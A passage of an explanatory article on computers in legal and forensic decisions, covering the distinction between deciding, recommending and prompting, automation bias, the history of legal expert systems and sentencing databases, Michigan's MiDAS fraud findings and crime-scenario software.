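# Replacing or assisting human judgement: AI in legal and forensic decisions

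## The difference between deciding, recommending and prompting

Artificial intelligence in legal and forensic decisions means computer programs that do part of the work of judges, criminal investigators and forensic examiners. Forensic examiners compare or interpret traces such as fingerprints, faces or DNA and report to investigators and courts. Lawyers and engineers proposed machines for legal reasoning in the mid-twentieth century, and statistical scores for a prisoner's risk of reoffending are older still. Much of the early legal work went into expert systems, programs that reason from rules or cases written down in advance by experts, and critics accused the builders of trying to replace lawyers. Police and laboratories later adopted software that searches and compares fingerprints, faces and DNA. Since about 2023, judges and researchers have been testing language models, AI systems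 that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

For a defendant, how much of the decision a machine takes over matters more than which technology it uses. In automated decision-making, the machine's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. In decision support, a person decides with the help of the machine's output. The machine is recommending if it supplies an answer, a score or a draft for the question the person has to settle. It is prompting if it raises a hypothesis or an objection, or points out missing evidence, and the person still has to find the answer.

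### One bail hearing, handled three ways

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether someone facing a criminal charge awaits trial at home or in jail. One hypothetical defendant is a 24-year-old man accused of burglary. He missed a court date two years ago, and his file lists no address.

When a program reads a case file and issues a detention order that the jail acts on, that is automated decision-making. It is still automated if a clerk stamps the order without opening the file, or if the detainee can complain to a judge a week later, because no person decided the case before he was detained.

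A program has less power when it only recommends. It reports "high risk", and the judge sees that label when she makes her decision. This is a recommendation even if the word "detain" never appears. The law determines how much of her decision the score covers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out in *Man and Machine* (2026) that judges in the bail cases analysed by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) could lawfully consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so a good score would cover nearly everything they could weigh. A judge passing sentence normally also has to consider retribution and deterrence, which a risk score does not measure.

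In the prompting version, the screen shows a question instead of an order or a score. It might ask whether anyone has checked for an address where the defendant could live. The judge asks the defence lawyer, who phones the defendant's sister to find out if she has a spare room. If she doesn't, he goes to jail. Either way, the judge learns whether he could stay with his sister, and the program neither decides nor recommends whether to grant bail.

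Prompting is safer than deciding or recommending, because a pointless question wastes a few minutes while a wrong detention order deprives someone of his liberty. But a question can still direct a judge's attention to the wrong thing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that the judges who did worse than a risk algorithm were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct before trial. A program that kept asking about addresses might help some defendants but harm those from out of state. A program can also phrase a recommendation as a question, as in "Has anyone noticed that he missed a court date?", which effectively recommends detention.

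### Levels of automation

Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes how a National Research Council committee, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed in 1951 what people do better and what machines do better. Critics complained that such lists invite engineers to look for places to replace the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later offered a ten-level scale as an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Most of the levels apply fairly easily to the bail hearing.

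| Level | What the computer does | At the bail hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The judge reads the file alone |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen lists release, release on conditions, money bail and detention |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Money bail and detention remain |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Detain" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The judge clicks "approve" and the order goes to the jail |
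| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time | The order goes out in ten minutes unless the judge stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The order goes out and the judge receives a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | The judge finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human | The judge finds out if the program sends a notice |
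| 10 | Decides and acts alone | No judge takes part |

A "high risk" score is close to level 4, and levels 7 to 10 are clearly automated decision-making. Level 6 is harder to classify. The judge can stop the order, but if the next case keeps her busy for those ten minutes, the man goes to jail without any person having decided that he should.

The scale has no separate level for prompting. Cummings explains that this is because it mainly ranks systems by who has the authority to make the final decision, and covers much less of how the human and the computer work together. By authority alone, a program that asks about the address would rank at level 1, the same as having no program at all, which can't be right. According to Cummings, Parasuraman and colleagues argued for applying the same ten levels to perception and cognition as well as to deciding. The program would then rank at the bottom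 for deciding and somewhat higher for gathering information.

### Formal power and actual influence

At level 4 or 5, nothing happens to the defendant unless the judge orders it. Laws that reserve certain decisions for people protect this formal power, which is separate from how much the machine influences what she orders.

Osborne, in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, describes how oversight in a laboratory can become mostly symbolic, even when the signature is genuine, because a scientist approves an AI output without fully understanding it or a reviewer defers to a polished summary. Osborne studies cognitive bias professionally, but the article is a practitioner's warning and contains no measurements. She sets a demanding test, in which the reviewer needs the capability, authority, time, training and information to challenge the tool, and should be able to explain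 how it affected the work. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* raises the same doubt about hospitals, where the usual account is that the system advises and the clinician decides.

The gap can open in the other direction too, when a court buys an expensive tool and the judges ignore it. To tell which is happening, one has to keep apart several things that people tend to lump together as "the algorithm's decision". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do this with a little notation. The machine's prediction is

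$$\widehat{Y}_M = f(X)$$

where $X$ stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's own prediction is

$$\widehat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

where $U$ stands for things that the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and $\varepsilon$ for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a demeanour that means little. Neither prediction is the decision $D$, because a judge may have other aims besides predicting correctly. The machine's influence is the difference between $D_H$, what judges decide alone, and $D_{H+M}$, what they decide with its output in view.

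Measuring how much a risk score changes judges' decisions requires a control group in which judges work without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, so they overrode it, meaning they decided differently, about 30% of the time. But a judge who never looked at the score might also match it 70% of the time if most of the cases are easy. In this trial, the rates of wrongly predicted reoffending did not differ significantly between the groups.

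Before computers, people also influenced legal decisions they had no authority to make. Judges setting bail said they weighed the charges, criminal record, employment and local ties, but Ebbesen and Konecni found in 1975 that they relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

### Who decides what, and how anyone can check it

An investigator decides what probably happened, whom to suspect and what evidence to look for next. These choices come early and are provisional, and many of them, such as not looking for a second suspect, leave no written record. A forensic examiner decides whether, or how strongly, a trace points to a particular source, and gives that as an opinion. The judge decides bail, sentence and, in some trials, guilt. Mistakes at one stage can affect decisions at later stages. Osborne notes that an opinion about forensic evidence can affect, among other things,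 charging decisions, plea negotiations, trial strategy and appeals.

Showing that a machine does any of this better than a person requires ground truth, an independent fact against which to mark a judgement right or wrong. The examiner's question, whether this finger left this mark, has a true answer. In a real case nobody knows it, but a researcher can ask volunteers to press known fingers on glass and then grade both examiners and software against the record.

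The ground truth for reoffending is incomplete. Researchers want to know whether a person committed another crime, but they only have records of rearrests and new convictions. Many crimes go unreported, and the number recorded varies with the resources of the local police. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as failure to appear in court, which depend less on policing. Outcomes are also missing for jailed defendants, who have no chance to miss a court date or commit a burglary outside, so nobody learns whether detaining them was a mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A jailed defendant might not have behaved like released defendants with the same file, because the judge may have jailed him for something the file does not contain.

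Two people can agree on every fact of a case and on the risk of another offence, and still differ by years on what sentence is fair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the legal correctness of an opinion and the right size of a damages award as intrinsically hard to measure, and fairness in sentencing seems at least as hard.

A bail risk tool produces a probability, and someone has to choose the point at which it counts as "high", such as a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending. A low threshold means jailing more people who would have committed no crime, while a high one means releasing more people who go on to commit crimes. Choosing between these errors is a value judgement, so more data will not settle it. A judge who reads "high risk" is therefore reading both a prediction and someone else's view of how much risk is too much.

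### Automation bias and tunnel vision

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes for clinical work. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them.

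Many measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct output from the software cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect output raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it. The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment in which AI advice improved performance overall and automation bias in its purest form occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though the sample may have had too few cases to tell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work or when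 they viewed AI favourably.

It is less clear that courts have this problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in one of the studies they review, the influence of the recommendations shrank over time. But this evidence is about risk scores, most of which are simple statistical instruments with a few inputs, and a bare label is probably easier to disregard than a page of fluent argument. Osborne worries about fluent text because people tend to find writing more credible when it is easy to read. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis.

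Even without AI, people can develop tunnel vision, committing early to one explanation of a case and neglecting the others. Findley and Scott (2006), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, reviewed more than 170 convictions that DNA evidence had overturned in 15 years. In almost every one, they found tunnel vision underlying the false confessions, mistaken eyewitnesses and forensic errors. They give three causes: ordinary habits of mind, the pressures of each role in an adversarial system, and rules that require a narrow focus. Keppens and Schafer, in *Knowledge Based Crime Scenario Modelling*, add that investigators need a theory of the case, but that settling on one too soon causes harm. Their remedy was a program that constructs alternative explanations of the evidence and suggests what further evidence would distinguish between them, which is a very pure form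 of prompting.

Prompting is meant to counter tunnel vision, but like other machine advice, it can feed automation bias. The prescribing software gave warnings, which are closer to prompts than to recommendations, and people still came to assume that no warning meant no problem. A judge who is used to a program that prompts her about missing addresses may stop checking for them herself. Blunt recommendations can counter tunnel vision too, if they contradict what the investigator already believes. Of the causes of tunnel vision that Findley and Scott name, a prompt might weaken a habit of mind, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to close the case.

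People distinguished between replacing and assisting human judgement when the tools were expert systems and risk scores. Does that distinction still hold for language models, which can decide, recommend or prompt depending on what the user types? And when a person makes the final decision, is that decision better if the machine gives the person a question instead of an answer?

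## Legal expert systems and what became of them, 1949 to 2015

Very few writers between 1949 and 1990 proposed replacing judges with machines, despite what the critics said. The best-known proposal had limits that are easy to miss in summaries of it.

### Early proposals

Loevinger (1949), in *Jurimetrics*, pointed out that existing machines could handle as many variables as a lawsuit has, and asked why nobody should build one to decide lawsuits. He answered that lawyers had nothing to put into it, because they work with words such as "negligence" and "due care" where scientists have numbers. By the time a judge has picked the word that fits, he has already decided the case.

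Loevinger wanted legal problems to be investigated scientifically, and he called this "jurimetrics". His questions included how well cross-examination tests testimony, how to keep statistics on individual judges, and how business machines could handle land titles and divorce records. By the time of a *Foreword* (1963) in the journal *Law and Contemporary Problems*, researchers had mostly settled on electronic storage and retrieval of legal texts, the behavioural study of decisions, and symbolic logic.

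In *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1970), Buchanan, a computer scientist, and Headrick, a lawyer, wanted computers to help lawyers argue. They thought that each profession misunderstood the other. Computer scientists imagined law as a stock of correct answers that a machine could retrieve quickly, while lawyers imagined the computer as a place to store cases. Lawyers rarely expect a clear answer, and they search cases and statutes for material to build an acceptable argument for their client. Buchanan and Headrick hoped that a program could take over parts of this work, and that lawyers would learn about their own reasoning by having to spell it out.

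*Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) considered computer judges at length. D'Amato, a law professor, assumed for the sake of argument that scholars had made the law completely determinate, so that even the hardest case had an answer in existing law. He then asked what society would gain or lose by letting a computer give that answer. He described his purpose as "jurisprudential and theoretical".

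His imagined computer works by multiple regression, a statistical method that gives each fact a weight. Researchers read the reported cases of a jurisdiction and record which facts the court relied on and who won. In its simplest form, the score for a case is

$$s = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

where each $x$ is 1 if a certain fact is present and 0 if it is absent. The program chooses the weights $b$ so that the scores come as close as possible to +1 in the cases that plaintiffs won and −1 in the cases that defendants won. In a new case, a lawyer types in the facts. A score of 0.476 means that the plaintiff wins, and a score of −0.77 means that the defendant does. Juries would still decide what happened, since no computer could tell whether a witness was lying.

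D'Amato would have started with procedure, jurisdiction, venue and choice of law (whose law applies when a dispute crosses a border). He thought criminal cases would be the worst place to begin. A higher court could review every score between −0.05 and 0.05, and judges would make the final decision where a result might offend public policy. Within those limits, his proposal would automate decisions, but only in a very small part of what courts do.

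Even a mistake on a "procedural" question, such as which state's law applies, can cost someone compensation. D'Amato discusses a 1965 case in which someone from Wisconsin was hurt as a passenger in a car in Nebraska. Nebraska's law would probably have barred compensation and Wisconsin's would probably have allowed it, so the choice of law decided whether the passenger was paid. The Wisconsin court overruled a long line of precedents and applied its own state's law. A program fitted to those precedents would have chosen Nebraska's. D'Amato accepts that his computer would keep applying old rules in this way, but replies that the legislature could change them at any time.

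His main opponent was the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in the 1960s had written DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the patient's statements into questions. He was appalled when psychiatrists proposed treating several hundred patients an hour with such a system. His 1976 objection to computer judges, quoted in *Legal Expert Systems* (Popple, 1990), would apply even if they decided every case correctly. He wrote that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

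D'Amato replies that Weizenbaum ignored costs. Most people cannot afford a therapist, so their alternative to a computer is no therapy. This is a good argument about therapy, but D'Amato concedes that it doesn't apply to courts, because the parties don't pay the judge. For courts, he relies instead on the money that litigants waste arguing about procedure, and on the suspicion that "human judgment" may be a euphemism for bias.

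Neither Weizenbaum nor D'Amato fully answers the other. Weizenbaum never shows that anyone would be harmed, and D'Amato's own design illustrates Weizenbaum's worry. D'Amato warns that if researchers carelessly included the parties' names, the computer might find that parties whose names have a certain number of letters tend to win, and apply that pattern to the next case. His design relies solely on the lawyers who select the facts to prevent this.

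Popple distinguishes judgment machines, which pronounce on a case as a judge would, from legal expert systems, which advise as a solicitor would. He traces judgment machines to a 1959 paper by Mehl, which still kept a role for humans, and then to D'Amato. According to Popple, as of 1990 nobody had built one that could pass judgment in any substantial area of law. A few programs came close in form. Some applications of the Australian software that Tyree describes in *The DataLex Project* simulated a court's decision, but universities used the software for teaching and demonstrations. Schmidt took up the question, posed by the Dutch computer scientist Van den Herik in 1991, of whether computers should judge cases if they are able to.

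### One person and the British Nationality Act

Most of the programs people built gave advice, and many of them used rules. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986) describes the most famous of these. Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London wrote out the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements.

Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, prints a rule in the style of that program. In ordinary English, it and two related rules from the Act come to this:

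1. A person is a British citizen if she was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and one of her parents was a British citizen at the time.
2. A person is also a British citizen if she was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and one of her parents was settled there at the time.
3. A parent was settled in the United Kingdom if he or she was ordinarily resident there and immigration law set no limit on how long he or she could stay.

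Leyla, an invented person, was born in Leeds on 3 March 1990 to two Turkish citizens. Her father has never lived in Britain. Her mother moved there in 1984 and may stay as long as she likes, but she spent fourteen of the eighteen months before the birth in Izmir, looking after her own father.

The program starts from the conclusion, that Leyla is a British citizen, and searches for a rule that would prove it. It finds rule 1 and asks the user where and when Leyla was born. The date is late enough, because the Act took effect on 1 January 1983. The program then asks whether either parent was a British citizen, and the user types "no". Rule 1 fails, so the program tries rule 2, which depends on whether a parent was settled. To check that, it goes to rule 3. Her father does not qualify, because he has never lived in Britain. Her mother has no time limit on her stay, so the only remaining condition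 is whether she was ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom on 3 March 1990.

Here the program has no more rules to apply, because the Act does not specify how many months in Izmir it takes for someone to stop being ordinarily resident in Leeds. The user has to answer the question instead. If the answer is yes, Leyla is British; otherwise she isn't, at least not under these rules.

Lawyers call an expression like "ordinarily resident" open-textured, which roughly means that nobody can define it completely. Popple sees two ways for a programmer to handle such an expression. The program can ask the user what the expression means, but this works only if the user is a legal expert, who has less need of the program. Or the programmer can turn court decisions about the expression into further rules, but those rules will probably contain open-textured words too.

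The program can flag "ordinarily resident" because its programmers knew that the expression was doubtful. Tyree gives an example in which they might not have known. A statute contained the words "every person shall", which a programmer would translate as a rule about all persons. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that the words did not cover solicitors. Lawyers who knew the field were not particularly surprised, but a program would have applied the rule to a solicitor without flagging any doubt. Its programmers could not have fixed this by looking up how courts had read "person" before, because in the English legal tradition a decision about a word in one statute is not binding authority on the same word in another.

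A rule-based program is therefore a recommending system, but part of its answer comes from the user and another part from choices the programmer made without noticing.

### The Latent Damage System

Two lawyers, Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind, applied the rule-based approach to a smaller statute. Their Latent Damage System, published in 1988, covered the time limits for suing over damage that nobody could see at first. Broadly, an owner can sue within six years of the damage or within three years of the date when he could reasonably have known about it, whichever is later, but not more than fifteen years after the mistake that caused it. If a builder lays bad foundations in 1980, the walls crack behind the plaster in 1982, and the owner finds the cracks in 1989, the six-year limit ends in 1988 but the three-year limit gives him until 1992. A computer can work out these dates easily,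 but a person again has to judge when the owner could reasonably have known about the damage.

The legislation takes up six dense pages, according to Leith, and the system was meant for people who were already experts. Leith counts it among the few legal expert systems that the public could obtain, when many others existed only as descriptions. It is unknown how many lawyers used it on a real client's problem, and neither Leith's history nor Susskind's *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, a survey based on a report of January 1990, gives any figures. Susskind concedes that commercial returns on AI in law had so far been low, except for American software that assembled documents from templates.

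In his writing, Susskind favoured systems that assist human judgement. *Expert Systems in Law* (Susskind, 1987) described programs to help general practitioners with problems beyond their own knowledge, and analysed a prototype for Scottish divorce law. In the later survey, he says that the user should be a lawyer or someone legally informed, that the system should serve as an "intelligent assistant" and not replace an expert, and that it should handle only problems that legal rules can solve.

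But the same survey explains how a firm could make money from such a system, by giving complex work to less experienced people and employing a higher proportion of lower-paid staff. The program assists the junior solicitor who uses it, but it also replaces the specialist whom the junior would otherwise have consulted, at least for that consultation. Susskind thought this would free specialists for harder problems. Leith describes a harsher idea in the background of the 1980s projects, that experts could be discarded once somebody had copied their knowledge into a product, though he did not believe the copying worked.

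### Leith's critique and the replies

Philip Leith had been attacking these systems since the mid-1980s. He started a doctorate on the subject in about 1981, lost faith in it, and published a paper fiercely criticising legal logic programming in 1986. One of his examiners was keen on Prolog and made him expand the section dismissing it. His history of the field is therefore an opponent's account and reads as partisan.

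Leith argues, first, that law is a contest rather than a body of agreed rules that can be typed into a computer. He and John Morison interviewed barristers, who valued knowing how to get things done in court more than knowing the content of the law. One licensing barrister said that previous decisions had defined every word of the statute, because the companies involved would pay to argue about any of them. Another thought that nearly every case depended on which judge heard it. Leith asks the reader to picture two lawyers waving conflicting printouts at a judge, each claiming that the computer's result favours his client.

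Leith also complains that the builders never found out what their users needed. David Bainbridge designed a program called CASE to help magistrates with sentencing. It organised the rules and let magistrates look up statutes and summaries of appeals, so that they could concentrate on the parts that were theirs to decide, such as the aims of the sentence. It never got beyond demonstrations. Leith suspects that magistrates did not find the technical law difficult, and saw no reason to let a program structure a decision they felt able to make themselves.

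Leith's third charge is that hardly anyone used any of these systems. He relies on evidence from the programs that had inspired the legal ones. Mycin, which advised on antibiotics, worked in the laboratory but was not used on hospital wards. Prospector, for mineral exploration, was reputed to be a hundred-million-dollar success, but members of its own team wrote to a journal to say that this had no factual basis. The team behind Dendral, a chemistry program, took it as one sign of success that users did not always report back about the problems they had solved. Leith takes it as a sign that nobody was using the program, which is at least as likely.

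His evidence on legal systems is thinner. He asserts that anyone who examines a supposedly working legal expert system will soon find that it is unused and not much better than a checklist. He names CASE but offers no survey. His opponents seem not to have produced usage records that would refute him, though after a decade of heavy public funding such records would probably exist if the systems had been widely used.

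Marek Sergot replied to Leith in a portrait of Kowalski published in 2002. Leith says Sergot thought him wrong on most or all counts. He retorts that the portrait leaves out what happened to logic programming afterwards, and quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that the movement had failed to live up to some of its most ambitious promises. That admission doesn't settle the argument about law, because Kowalski was explaining why programmers preferred languages like Java. A language can be less popular with programmers and still work well for writing out a nationality statute.

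In response, Susskind agreed that the systems could not reason from principle, policy or purpose, but argued that legal philosophy offers no fundamental objection to a system that sticks to rules and advises someone who knows some law. Ennals, in a review of *Expert systems in law*, thought this ended a "dialogue of the deaf". Ennals had worked under Kowalski and was hardly neutral, but he wrote that Leith was correct that the logic programmers didn't know enough law, though he had misunderstood what they were trying to do.

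Within Susskind's limits, Leith's first objection is much weaker. A lawyer who knows that the meaning of licensing statutes is fiercely disputed can treat the program's answer as an opening position. The other two objections are harder to answer. Susskind predicted that many systems would fail because the organisations they were built for would never accept them. By 1990 he was also writing that it was still too early to say whether such systems could pay for themselves or fit into a firm.

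### From "expert system" to "decision support system"

Leith writes that by 2000 most people in the field had lowered their expectations and replaced the term "legal expert system" with "decision support system".

Changing the name from "expert system" to "decision support system" apparently made little difference to rule-based programs. A program that prompts the user for birth dates and then outputs that Leyla is a British citizen works the same way, and recommends an answer, under either name. Susskind was already calling his systems assistants when "expert system" was still a selling point. The new name did change what users were promised. Popple had defined a legal expert system as one whose output should need no further legal analysis, and had deliberately excluded tools that merely assist a lawyer. The term "decision support system" does not imply that the output needs no further analysis,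 so a lawyer who has to check all of it has less reason to complain.

The design of legal expert systems did change, starting in the 1980s, well before the name did. The change came from people who thought rules were the wrong way to represent court decisions.

### Programs that argue both sides

Morrison (1992), in *Towards a Computational Model of a Theory of Legal Reasoning*, shows the limits of rules with an English case from 1938. A Mr Daniels asked for a bottle of R. White's lemonade in a pub and drank some of it at home with his wife. It contained carbolic acid. The publican was liable under a short chain of rules. If a buyer asks for a drink by name, it is a sale by description. In such a sale, a seller who deals in those goods promises that they are fit to be sold, and lemonade with acid in it is not. A program can follow that chain easily, but Morrison notes that small changes to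 the facts quickly leave the user unsure how to answer the program's questions. For example, if Mr Daniels had pointed at a shelf and said "one of those", the user might not know whether that was a sale by description. Lawyers on both sides would look for the most similar past case.

Popple describes FINDER, a program by Alan Tyree and colleagues that compares a dispute about lost property with past cases. Tyree's team selected the leading cases and listed the features that mattered in them. If a customer finds a bracelet on the floor of a shop and the shopkeeper claims it, the user enters the features of the dispute, and FINDER measures how close the dispute is to each past case. It then shows the nearest case, which amounts to a recommendation, and lists the differences. To avoid misleading the user, it also finds and explains the nearest case that went the other way, which gives the user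 a reason to doubt the recommendation.

Popple thought this was closer to what lawyers need. A lawyer who likes the result of an old case argues that it doesn't differ from hers in any important way, and one who dislikes the result looks for a difference. An answer alone doesn't help with either task, even if it is probably right.

HYPO went further and did without a verdict. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed it in the 1980s for American disputes over trade secrets. Suppose a small company explains its secret process to a large one during merger talks. The talks fail, and the large company starts using the process. HYPO describes such a dispute by its dimensions, which are features that tend to help one side, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret or whether the owner had taken security measures. From these it constructs an argument in three steps:

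- For the small company, it cites a past case that the owner of a secret won and that shares features with this one.
- For the large company, it points out the differences, for example that the earlier owner had never revealed the secret in negotiations, and cites a case that the owner lost.
- For the small company again, it explains why that second case is different.

HYPO could also pose hypothetical variations of a problem, according to Morrison's glossary, and this ability gave it its name. If a signed promise of confidentiality would strengthen the small company's position in one variation, the lawyer may think to ask her client whether anyone signed one. Keppens and Schafer's crime-scenario software would later prompt detectives in a similar way.

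CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed with Ashley in the 1990s, turned the method into a course for law students. It replaced dimensions with simpler factors that are either present or absent, and it added a hierarchy of reasons why each factor matters, so students could argue about whether a difference between two cases was important. In Aleven and Ashley's trials, students who practised with CATO improved their basic skills in arguing from cases about as much as students taught in small groups by an experienced instructor. The instructor's students did better on a longer written assignment.

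Neither HYPO nor CATO became a tool for judges, and it is not obvious that a judge would want one, since the lawyers on each side are already paid to find the best cases for their client. Both programs also needed someone to read every past case and mark which features were present, a laborious step that D'Amato's regression also required. Each program covered one branch of law, with a library of cases small enough for a few people to read by hand.

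### Sentencing information systems

Judges did get a tool of their own for sentencing, the sentencing information system, which is a database of past sentences. In many countries the law leaves judges a wide choice of sentence, and nobody argues from a list of rules. The judge enters the offence and a few facts about the offender, and the system shows what other judges imposed in similar cases, perhaps as a bar chart running from fines to long prison terms. Unlike the risk scores that some courts also use, it makes no prediction about the offender. It leaves open which sentence is right, although a chart showing that many similar cases ended in eighteen months is a fairly strong hint.

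In Canada, the criminologist Anthony Doob ran such systems for judges in several provinces during the 1980s, but few judges used them. Doob concluded that most judges were not very interested in what their colleagues were doing in comparable cases, which casts doubt on the assumption that judges want consistency and only lack the data.

Researchers at the University of Strathclyde tried to avoid that outcome in Scotland. From 1993 they designed a decision support system with the judges of the High Court, who helped to decide how it should classify offences. The judges received the system, but the courts later let it lapse. In *Resolute Ambivalence* (2000), Cyrus Tata, one of the researchers, examined why judiciaries do not institutionalise such systems. Leith had accused the builders of expert systems of failing to consult users, but consultation was evidently not enough to keep a system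 in use.

New South Wales is the exception, because judges and lawyers there routinely use a sentencing database. The state's Judicial Commission, a public body that also trains judges, has run it since around the end of the 1980s. They probably use it partly because the same system gives them legislation, judgments and practical guides for running a trial, so they already have it open. Australia's High Court has warned about how people use the statistics. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), it held that a record of past sentences shows what judges have done, but does not show that they were right or mark the limits of what a judge may do.

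Magistrates never adopted CASE, which offered rules, but judges in New South Wales adopted a database of their colleagues' past decisions, which they remained free to ignore. Three countries are too few to prove anything, but judges still made the decisions in all of them, and did not use the software where it was unwelcome.

### Where software did replace officials

A clerk in a benefits office cannot decline to use a system that the agency installs to decide claims, and the claimant may never have met the clerk. Rule-based software actually took over decisions in this kind of administration, in student grants, traffic fines and unemployment benefits.

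Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and speeding fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and uses her discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, a computer guides her through the case and limits what she can do. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles the case from beginning to end. A camera photographs a speeding car's number plate, software finds the owner, and the fine arrives by post. The remaining staff maintain the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

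This can be fairer than what it replaces, because a camera treats every driver the same. But Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to the people who turn the statute into software. When a programmer decides what counts as "income" for a student grant, she settles it for every student, perhaps without a judge or legislator ever reviewing her choice. In Leyla's case, a user had to say what "ordinarily resident" meant, but a system-level bureaucracy has no user to ask, so someone has to fix an answer in advance or find a way to avoid the question.

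This went badly in Michigan, where the unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013, partly to look for fraud. MiDAS compared what people had reported in their benefit claims with the wages their employers had reported. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that someone who had since found work had no reason to check. If no answer came within about ten days, MiDAS could find the claimant guilty of fraud without an official looking at the file. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

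Many mismatches had innocent causes. MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked through January, lost his job and claimed benefits in February would appear to have earned wages while claiming. Fraud also requires intent, which is at least as open-textured as "ordinarily resident". MiDAS treated silence, or a wrongly ticked box, as proof of intent.

The agency stopped these fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. Of the first 22,427 it reviewed, 93% were wrong. That figure covers only findings of fraud, so it doesn't show how often MiDAS handled ordinary claims correctly, but a human fraud investigator with such a record would probably lose the job. A larger review in 2017 found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automatic findings were wrong. It also covered some 22,600 cases in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those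 were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so we can't credit the whole gap to the staff.

The people it accused spent years in court. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that Michigan had taken their property without due process by punishing them before giving them a real chance to answer. The state objected that they could not sue it for money on that ground. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle. By then some claimants had waited almost nine years, and a number had gone bankrupt.

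## Software that proposes explanations investigators have missed, 2002 to 2012

Detectives can overlook innocent explanations, as MiDAS did. In 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and a forensic scientist later testified that he was 99% certain that two of the six men on trial had handled explosives. His test could also give a positive result for other substances, including the coating on some playing cards, and the men had been playing cards on a train shortly before their arrest. The men, who became known as the Birmingham Six, went to prison in 1975 and were released in 1991.

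That year the British government set up the Runciman Commission to examine criminal justice in England and Wales, including how police investigate and what part experts play. Keppens and Schafer, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, designed their program with those two problems in mind. Studies of the wrongful convictions had repeatedly found tunnel vision among police officers, and David Dixon, whom Keppens and Schafer cite, considered it the main cause of miscarriages of justice.

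Like Findley and Scott, Keppens and Schafer blame both habits of mind and the pressures of the job. A police force counts a case as solved when a court convicts someone, so its officers value evidence of guilt more than evidence against their theory. In *A scenario-driven decision support system for serious crime investigation*, Shen, Keppens and colleagues (2007) contrast these officers with scientists, who at least sometimes look for rival explanations and try to eliminate them.

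A detective could in principle do the same by listing the plausible explanations of the evidence, working out what else each would have left behind, and looking for it. Keppens and Schafer thought that this takes discipline that is hard to teach and experience that only senior investigators have. They proposed a program that would do the first two steps and leave the search to the detective. They also argued that such a program is free of institutional and emotional bias, but this is only half true, because the people who write down its knowledge might still care whether the case gets closed.

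### Fragments of cases instead of whole cases

Software that relies on past cases works best for crimes that repeat. An expert system called AREST profiled suspects in armed robberies, and other programs searched old burglary files for similar methods. A suspicious death may resemble nothing on file, and nobody has a list of all the ways a person can come to be found hanging. The programmers who encoded the British Nationality Act could include every route to citizenship because Parliament had already listed them.

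Parts of these stories do recur, however. Asphyxiation can leave petechiae, which are small red or purple spots in the eyes, whether someone strangled the victim or he hanged himself. Keppens and Schafer therefore stored single causal steps, which they call scenario fragments, and had the program assemble them into complete scenarios. One of their fragments reads roughly as follows:

- If a person has died of a certain cause, and a medical examiner is available,
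- assuming that the examiner investigates the cause of death and diagnoses it correctly,
- then there will be a report that names this cause.

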